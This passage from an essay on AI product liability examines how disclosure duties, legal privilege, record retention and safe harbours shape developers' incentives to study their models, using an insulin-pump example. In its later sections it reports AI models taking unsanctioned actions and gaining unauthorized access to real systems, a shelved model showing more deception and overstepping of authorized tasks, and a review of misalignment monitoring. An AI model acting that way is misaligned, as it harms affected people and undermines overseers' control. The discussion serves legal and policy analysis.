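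The Directive's presumptions can reverse this. If they raise the victims' chances of winning without records from 40% to 70%, not inspecting the model costs €140,000, and inspecting it is cheaper again. The presumption for excessively difficult cases is the most useful here because it can help a claimant even when the developer never created the evidence. The presumption for withheld evidence helps less, since a developer cannot withhold the results of an inspection it never made.

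The presumptions therefore give claimants less reason to demand a mechanistic explanation, since claimants can win without one. But the presumptions also make flaws more expensive for developers, which gives developers more reason to find them, by whatever method is cheapest.

### Would a duty to disclose make developers learn less?

A developer may also avoid looking inside its model because it would have to share the results. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse this with an economic model in which each company sells a different product and does not know at first how dangerous that product is. Each company can find out, at a cost that varies between companies, and can then prove the result to buyers. Buyers know the average risk of such products, but not whether a particular company has investigated its own.

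If disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good results and withhold bad ones. Silence makes buyers only somewhat suspicious, because a silent company may not have looked. If disclosure is mandatory, a company that looks has to publish whatever it finds. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes detect whether a company is withholding information it must disclose.

Disclosure rules can change how much a developer would pay to learn whether its product is safe. Suppose the product is equally likely to be safe or risky, and the developer's profit is €12 million if buyers know it is safe and €2 million if they know it is risky. Under mandatory disclosure, a developer that hasn't looked earns €6 million, while one that looks earns €7 million on average, so it would pay up to €1 million to find out. Under voluntary disclosure, buyers suspect that a silent developer is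 hiding bad news, which reduces its profit to €5 million. A developer that looks earns €12 million if it finds good news and €5 million if it finds bad news and stays silent. That averages €8.5 million, so it would pay up to €3.5 million to find out.

Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information that companies have, but companies acquire less of it than under voluntary disclosure, so either rule can be better for society. Polinsky and Shavell find the same under negligence, because companies in their model take proper care and so never owe damages, which leaves buyers worried about the harm that remains. Under strict liability the two rules have the same effect. Buyers know they will be fully compensated, so they don't need to know the risk, and the company accounts for the risk in its price.

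This suggests that duties to disclose should be a weaker deterrent to learning under the Directive than under American negligence law. The comparison is loose, however, because Polinsky and Shavell consider disclosure to buyers before a sale, whereas a disclosure order under Article 9 comes after an injury and helps the claimant win. Their result for strict liability also depends on full compensation. The insulin patient would much rather know about the unit errors beforehand, and so would a pump maker that could add a dose limit.

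Polinsky and Shavell note that disclosure would always be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate. Two American safety rules show that it can't. Bicycle makers have to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers have to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not how poisonous the smoke is. A rule that required AI developers to run particular tests would have similar gaps, and a developer worried about liability might run only those tests.

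### The foreseeability paradox

Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* applies the problem of ignorance to AI. People are good at predicting each other because they share biology, experience and culture, but the same instincts mislead them about AI. An image classifier that seemed to recognize wolves had learned to recognize snow, and a self-driving Uber hit a pedestrian because its software did not account for jaywalking. Ordinary users cannot foresee such errors. The developer of a closed model could foresee them, given time and resources, but Rane argues that it has the least incentive to do so.

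Rane supports the claim about unpredictability with research on cognition and AI, but gives much less support for the claim about incentives. That claim rests largely on the observation that developers control the information and face competitive pressure to keep it secret. Rane even writes that developers do have an incentive to measure their systems' behaviour internally, but seldom have one to share the results or investigate harm thoroughly. This narrower claim is more plausible, because a developer needs to know how its model behaves to sell it, but gains less from investigating how the model might injure a stranger.

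Rane also goes too far in saying that the makers of the main closed models publish no testing of how their systems could go wrong. In its answer to the *Raine* lawsuit, OpenAI cited its published safety scorecard and said that GPT-4o had passed tests on users' mental health. Developers have also published a good deal of interpretability research, though explaining how a model works in general is different from searching a product for a flaw that might lead to a lawsuit.

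The proposed remedy goes further than the evidence for the problem supports. Courts would presume that AI behaves less predictably than people, and that nobody should use it where its decisions could seriously harm someone. A developer could rebut these presumptions with published analyses of its model's behaviour, independent tests that represent how people really use it, and data and code that others can check. Developers that did this would have more protection in court, while the others would face full liability. This kind of rule made it pay to look inside the model in the €50,000 example, because it makes having no evidence more expensive.

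Its weakness is that it relies on developers to publish their results. A developer whose tests went badly could say nothing and face the same presumption as a competitor that never tested, much as companies hide bad results when disclosure is voluntary. Rane would therefore combine the presumptions with regulations that require developers to test and disclose. The presumption against using AI wherever it could cause serious harm is also very broad, and would cover an insulin pump that makes fewer mistakes than patients do.

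### Evidence from other industries

The models predict that companies will investigate less when their findings could hurt them in court. This prediction is hard to test because a study that a company decided not to run leaves no record. Polinsky and Shavell cite an empirical study of a switch from voluntary to mandatory disclosure, but it measured what consumers bought, not how much companies tested.

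They also point to lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx, Guidant's medical devices, Ford cars and tobacco, in which what the companies knew about the risks was an issue. These cases show that internal documents can hurt a defendant. But they are poor evidence of how common deliberate ignorance is, because a company that never investigated has no incriminating study for a claimant to find. If anything, they show that large companies often investigate despite the legal risk.

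Conor Dwyer Reynolds, in a 2016 article that Ramakrishnan cites, found that claimants' lawyers played a direct, investigatory role in starting car recalls. Reynolds argues that they investigate more when they have to compare a design's risks and benefits, since this usually means hiring an engineer. Strict liability could reduce this investigation, because claimants who do not have to prove fault have less reason to uncover it. So negligence liability may encourage claimants' lawyers to investigate a company's products, even if it discourages some companies from doing so themselves.

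Car makers, drug companies and chemical producers also have regulators that can demand tests or reports. Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers have no such regulators, so the fear of lawsuits should discourage them more from examining their models. The point about regulators is fair for most AI products in the United States, but less true in the European Union, where the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them.

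The first lawsuits against AI developers offer a little evidence that ignorance is a risky legal strategy. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer answered a claim about its model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions, which is hard to prove without records. The claimants attack gaps in the testing. The Raine family, for example, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week to release it a day before a Google model. If a jury accepts that allegation, skipping tests could cost OpenAI more in damages than anything its completed tests found.

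## Retention, legal privilege and proposals to protect internal safety research

A developer that has studied its model's internals may try to keep the findings out of court. It can avoid writing them down, delete them on a short schedule, or have lawyers direct the research so that the results count as confidential legal communications. These practices can be lawful, but US law prohibits destroying findings when a lawsuit is likely. Much of Europe has no equivalent general duty to preserve evidence.

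### Findings that nobody writes down

American law does not require companies to write down what their employees learn, except where a statute requires particular records. Lawyers often advise employees to write less. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) defends such advice as routine and cites a lawyers' guide called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*.

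Keeping no record of interpretability findings protects a developer less than it seems to. If a patient sues over a wrong insulin dose, the patient's lawyer can question engineers under oath, and an engineer who remembers finding a feature in the model that confuses units has to say so. Interpretability research is also hard to do without leaving a record, because the experiments run as code and save their results in files. A developer that wants no record would mostly have to skip the research, which a jury may consider careless.

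### Deleting records on a schedule

In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), a case about shredding documents related to the energy company Enron, the Supreme Court said that businesses commonly adopt document retention policies, partly to keep information from others, including the government. Managers may ordinarily tell employees to follow a valid policy. Keeping records for only a short time can also protect users' privacy.

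A company must stop routinely deleting relevant records once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit. Suppose the developer deletes its logs after 30 days and the overdose happens on 1 March. If the pump's maker reports the hospitalization on 5 March and asks what went wrong, the developer should probably expect a claim and save the log. If the developer hears nothing until the patient's lawyer writes on 20 April, its deletion of the log on 31 March was lawful.

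Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge sanction a party that loses electronic information after failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, if the information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the patient tell the jury about the missing log. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the log was unfavourable, or enter judgment against the developer, only if the developer intended to deprive the patient of the evidence.

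The patient therefore gets limited help if the developer was merely careless, even if the lost log was the only evidence of whether the model or the pump failed. Until the rule changed in 2015, some federal courts allowed juries to draw the stronger inference when evidence was lost through negligence.

Google's experience shows the risk of very short retention. Its employees' chats disappeared after 24 hours unless someone turned history on. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had not properly preserved chats for litigation over its app store, and the jury in *Epic v. Google* was told it could infer that the missing messages were unfavourable to Google.

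The duty to preserve evidence covers models as well as messages. Cen and colleagues point out that updating or retiring a model can prevent anyone from examining the version responsible for a harm. A developer that expects a claim should therefore keep that version in working order.

Claimants must preserve evidence too, so the patient should not reset the pump. Defendants can overuse the argument that a claimant failed to do this. Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial* reports that Meta sought spoliation sanctions against state attorneys general, which would have barred a whistleblower from testifying. The judge refused, calling the request an obvious attempt to eliminate a strong witness.

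### Weaker preservation duties in Europe

In England, lawyers must tell their clients to preserve relevant documents as soon as litigation is in prospect. Germany has no general duty of this kind, but under § 444 of its Code of Civil Procedure, if a party destroys a document to stop an opponent from using it, the court may treat the opponent's account of the document's contents as proved. German courts have extended this rule to other kinds of evidence and to negligent destruction, and they can reverse the burden of proof.

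A German court could thus treat a careless developer more harshly than Rule 37(e) allows. But the patient would have to show that the developer should have recognized that the log would matter in a lawsuit. That is difficult if the developer deleted it on schedule without having heard of the accident.

The Directive does not fill this gap. It presumes a defect when a defendant fails to disclose evidence at its disposal, but a developer can argue that a log it deleted a year earlier is no longer at its disposal. The patient could ask a German court to secure the evidence before suing, under § 485 of the Code of Civil Procedure. But if logs are kept for only 30 days, someone recovering in hospital would have to find a lawyer and apply within that time.

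### Sending research through lawyers

In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court explained that the privilege does not protect the underlying facts. An engineer's email asking a lawyer whether unit errors could lead to liability is privileged, but the patient can still ask the engineer how often the errors occur.

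Labeling a document privileged doesn't make it privileged. According to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*, a federal judge ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 documents again, after the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged a "culture of privilege abuse" and mentioned Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv".

Work-product protection covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare in anticipation of litigation. It is weaker than attorney-client privilege because the other side can obtain factual material if it has a substantial need and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship. If the developer's lawyers commissioned experiments on a model version that no longer exists, the patient would have a strong argument for seeing the results. The lawyers' own opinions would normally remain protected.

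Privilege can extend to consultants who help a lawyer give legal advice, but courts examine the company's actual reason for hiring them. After a data breach, the law firm Clark Hill refused to give an expert analysis of the breach to Guo Wengui, who was suing it. A federal court ordered the firm to disclose the analysis in January 2021. Baker McKenzie's *Protecting privilege over forensic incident reports in data breach cases* (2021) explains that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied because such reports were part of the ordinary course of business. According to Alston & Bird (2021), the court found that Clark Hill's true objective was to obtain cybersecurity expertise rather than legal advice.

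The same reasoning would apply to most interpretability research. A developer has to understand what caused the tenfold dose to repair its model, so it would probably commission a study even if nobody threatened to sue. Alston & Bird recommend clearly separating an ordinary investigation from one conducted for legal purposes. If the developer runs both, the patient can probably obtain the ordinary report, but the developer may leave the most damaging analysis to the lawyers' team.

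### How lawyers changed breach investigations

The best evidence of how privilege affects internal investigations comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. It found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited their direct contact with the client company, and restricted who inside the company could see their conclusions. Law firms also increasingly told investigators not to write a final report.

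Lawyers also insisted on hiring security firms that knew little about the client's networks, because an existing supplier's work looks more like ordinary business. One investigator described dealing with a company lawyer who specialized in real estate and knew nothing about the relevant security standards. Schwarcz and colleagues cite a report from the security company CrowdStrike that outside lawyers directed 49% of the company's investigations in 2020.

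The FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* quotes the study's finding that some lawyers tried, before a breach, to prevent risk assessments from showing "significant or glaring vulnerabilities". An AI developer's lawyer could similarly object to a safety report that marks unit errors in red.

The interviews describe how lawyers and investigators work, but they don't measure how often each practice occurs or how many breaches resulted. They also concern cybersecurity rather than AI, but AI developers face similar legal rules, so at least some of their lawyers probably give similar advice.

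### Meta's lawyers and research on teenagers

The clearest judicial account of lawyers influencing safety research is an October 2025 order by the Superior Court of the District of Columbia in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* The District had sued Meta under its own consumer protection law. Meta handed over four documents containing messages between its researchers, then tried to take them back, claiming they were privileged.

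Two of the documents passed on lawyers' advice to remove findings about teenagers' developmental vulnerability because government investigators could use them. The third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation for executives about harmful content. The messages dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already defending related lawsuits.

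Judge Yvonne Williams applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. In the District of Columbia, the exception also covers other misconduct fundamentally inconsistent with the adversary system. She found probable cause that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its potential liability, but expressly did not decide whether it had done so. According to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*, Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

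Two California courts considered the same documents in January 2026 and rejected the exception. The Chamber's brief, which supports Meta, quotes both rulings. The federal court, which had sworn statements from employees, found that the versions from before and after the advice still existed. The state court held that advice about the direction, description or publication of research remains privileged if nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

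Judge Williams refused to reconsider her ruling, and the District's highest court let it stand in July 2026. The court found that Meta had not shown a "clear and indisputable" right to have it overturned, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*. Because that test is demanding, the decision does not establish that her interpretation was correct.

The California approach is easier to apply because a judge can determine whether someone destroyed a finding, whereas almost any advice on reducing legal risk makes liability harder to prove. But a lawyer's advice to an AI developer not to search its model for dangerous features would stay secret under this approach, although the patient could still tell the jury that no search took place.

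The crime-fraud exception may not cover a study that starts after the harm. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) refused to apply it to a document created after the alleged crime. The plaintiffs cited no authority for extending the exception that far and did not claim that the crime was ongoing.

### Repairs and studies after an accident

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a claimant from using a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning, if the measure would have made the injury less likely. The claimant can use it for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes this. The rule limits what a jury may hear, so it does not by itself prevent discovery.

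Suppose the developer studies the overdose, traces it to the feature that confuses units and releases a version with that feature weakened. The new version is a later measure, but the study probably isn't. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the rule on later measures does not exclude an analysis of an accident merely because it might lead to a repair. Several other appeals courts take a similar view, though a judge might remove a study's recommendations before the jury sees it.

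An experiment that tests a repair is harder to classify. If researchers find that weakening the feature reduces unit errors from 30 to 3 in 10,000 dialogues, the result helps explain the accident and shows that the repair works. The patient has a good argument that the test is not yet a measure, because no pump becomes safer until the developer changes the model its customers use.

In August 2026, Anthropic described changes it had made after its models gained unauthorized access to real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published that September, examined the models' behaviour. If an affected company sued, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 would probably prevent it from using the changes to prove negligence, but would probably not exclude the assessment.

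State rules can differ from the federal rule on evidence of later repairs. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court held that the state's equivalent does not apply to strict product liability, so an insulin patient suing there could use the repair itself as evidence of a defect.

### What AI developers publish and withhold

A developer's public safety report may give a more favourable impression than its internal version. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examines the August 2026 report. The reviewers worked only from the report's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

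Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic withheld more from a later publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep other developers from using its confidential information to speed up their own work. That is a commercial and safety reason, and nothing in METR's account suggests that fear of lawsuits played a part. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important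 evidence it could and could not discuss.

Much of this evidence is irrelevant to an insulin overdose. When the evidence is relevant to a person's injury, METR's table could help them identify documents to request. Keeping information out of a public report does not make it privileged, and sharing it with an outside evaluator makes it harder to claim that it was a confidential communication with a lawyer.

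OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer may act on internal findings before anyone is hurt. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks. If a later model injured someone by exceeding its authority, Astra's test results could help prove that OpenAI knew about the risk. Rule 407 would not apply, because OpenAI shelved Astra before the injury.

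Regulators can demand documents that developers have not published. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that the US Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI 50-page demands covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

An agency's demand for documents makes deleting them much riskier, though it is not a finding of wrongdoing. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison. Injured people do not normally get access to the agency's copies, but they can request the company's own in discovery if the documents are relevant to their claim.

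### A privilege for safety research

Some American courts have recognized a privilege for a company's critical analysis of itself, but many have rejected it. A statute could create a more reliable privilege. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* calls on Congress to create one for data breach investigations. Schwarcz and colleagues would protect incident-response material whether or not lawyers were involved, but require companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis.

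Medicine and aviation offer models for protecting internal safety research. Under a 2005 federal law, hospitals can analyse errors with a patient safety organization, and the analysis cannot be used in most lawsuits, though the patient's medical record remains available. In aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection excludes accidents and crimes. After a crash, claimants cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the probable cause, but they can use its investigators' factual reports.

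An AI privilege could make a similar distinction. Logs, model weights and routine evaluations would remain available, while a study done after the accident to explain it would be privileged. The insulin patient would have to pay an expert to repeat the study's experiments, which could be too expensive for a small claim. Losing the study would matter less for proving what the developer knew before the accident, because a later study does not show that.

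Extending the privilege to research from before the accident would hurt the patient's case far more. The internal note may be the only proof that the developer knew about the source of the unit errors, and no expert can reconstruct what the developer knew. The benefit might also be small. In the earlier example where half of the flaws turned up too late to repair, the privilege would reduce the developer's expected cost of looking for flaws from €178,000 to €158,000, but not looking would still be cheaper, at €140,000.

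It is also unclear how many developers need this encouragement. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) examines a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. Anthropic published this study without a special privilege. But the institute had already made the incident public, so the study's publication is weak evidence of how developers treat flaws that nobody else has noticed.

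### A safe harbour for documented testing

A safe harbour would limit the liability of developers that tested their models properly and kept the records. Ohio's 2018 data protection law gives businesses a defence to some claims over data breaches if their security programmes follow recognized standards. The RISE Act, a 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would give AI developers conditional immunity when professionals use their products, if the developers publish specified documentation.

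Immunity for safety testing could harm claimants by protecting a developer that ran a test, whatever the test found. The insulin developer's evaluation documented the unit errors. If that were enough for immunity, the patient could lose because the developer had recorded the danger, even though it then ignored it. A better rule would require the developer to fix serious flaws or warn customers, and would let the patient challenge whether the tests were adequate.

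A smaller benefit, such as protection from punitive damages, would be easier to justify because it would give the developer a reason to test without reducing the patient's compensation. European countries could not use a safe harbour to weaken claims under the Directive, which does not let them add their own defences.

### Keeping model versions and logs

Requiring developers to retain model versions would cost claimants almost nothing and need not cost developers much. One copy of a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, occupies two terabytes. Storing it for ten years at $0.02 per gigabyte a month costs about $4,800. The developer would also have to preserve working software and protect the old weights from theft, which could cost considerably more.

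Storing logs may be cheap too. If each log from the 10,000 pumps in the earlier example takes 20 kilobytes, a year's logs occupy about 292 gigabytes and cost around $70 a year to store at the same price. Privacy is a greater concern, since the logs contain medical information about thousands of people who may never sue. A law could require longer retention only for high-risk uses, restrict access to the logs, and let patients keep copies of their own logs.

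Anthropic's investigation shows how useful old records can be. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents. In August 2026 it discovered that it had missed some transcripts, and these revealed a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a preliminary scan had flagged, and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity. If Anthropic had deleted the January transcripts after 30 days, it could not have found the fourth incident this way.

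### Access for independent experts

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already lets an American judge appoint an expert, as German courts routinely do. A new law could go further by requiring developers to give that expert the preserved model, enough computing power and help from engineers. This would most help people whose claims are too small to cover the cost of their own interpretability research.

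METR's reviews suggest that such access would be worthwhile, since Anthropic's private evidence changed the reviewers' view of its monitoring. But the terms of those reviews would not suit a lawsuit, where a defendant should not be able to veto an expert's report or remove the most informative evidence, though a judge could keep trade secrets out of the public version.

Claimants would also depend heavily on one appointed expert, who might have worked for the developer or hope to do so. If only that expert could examine the model, the claimants' lawyers would struggle to challenge a mistaken explanation. The judge could reduce these risks by requiring experts to disclose their financial ties and letting each side propose experiments.
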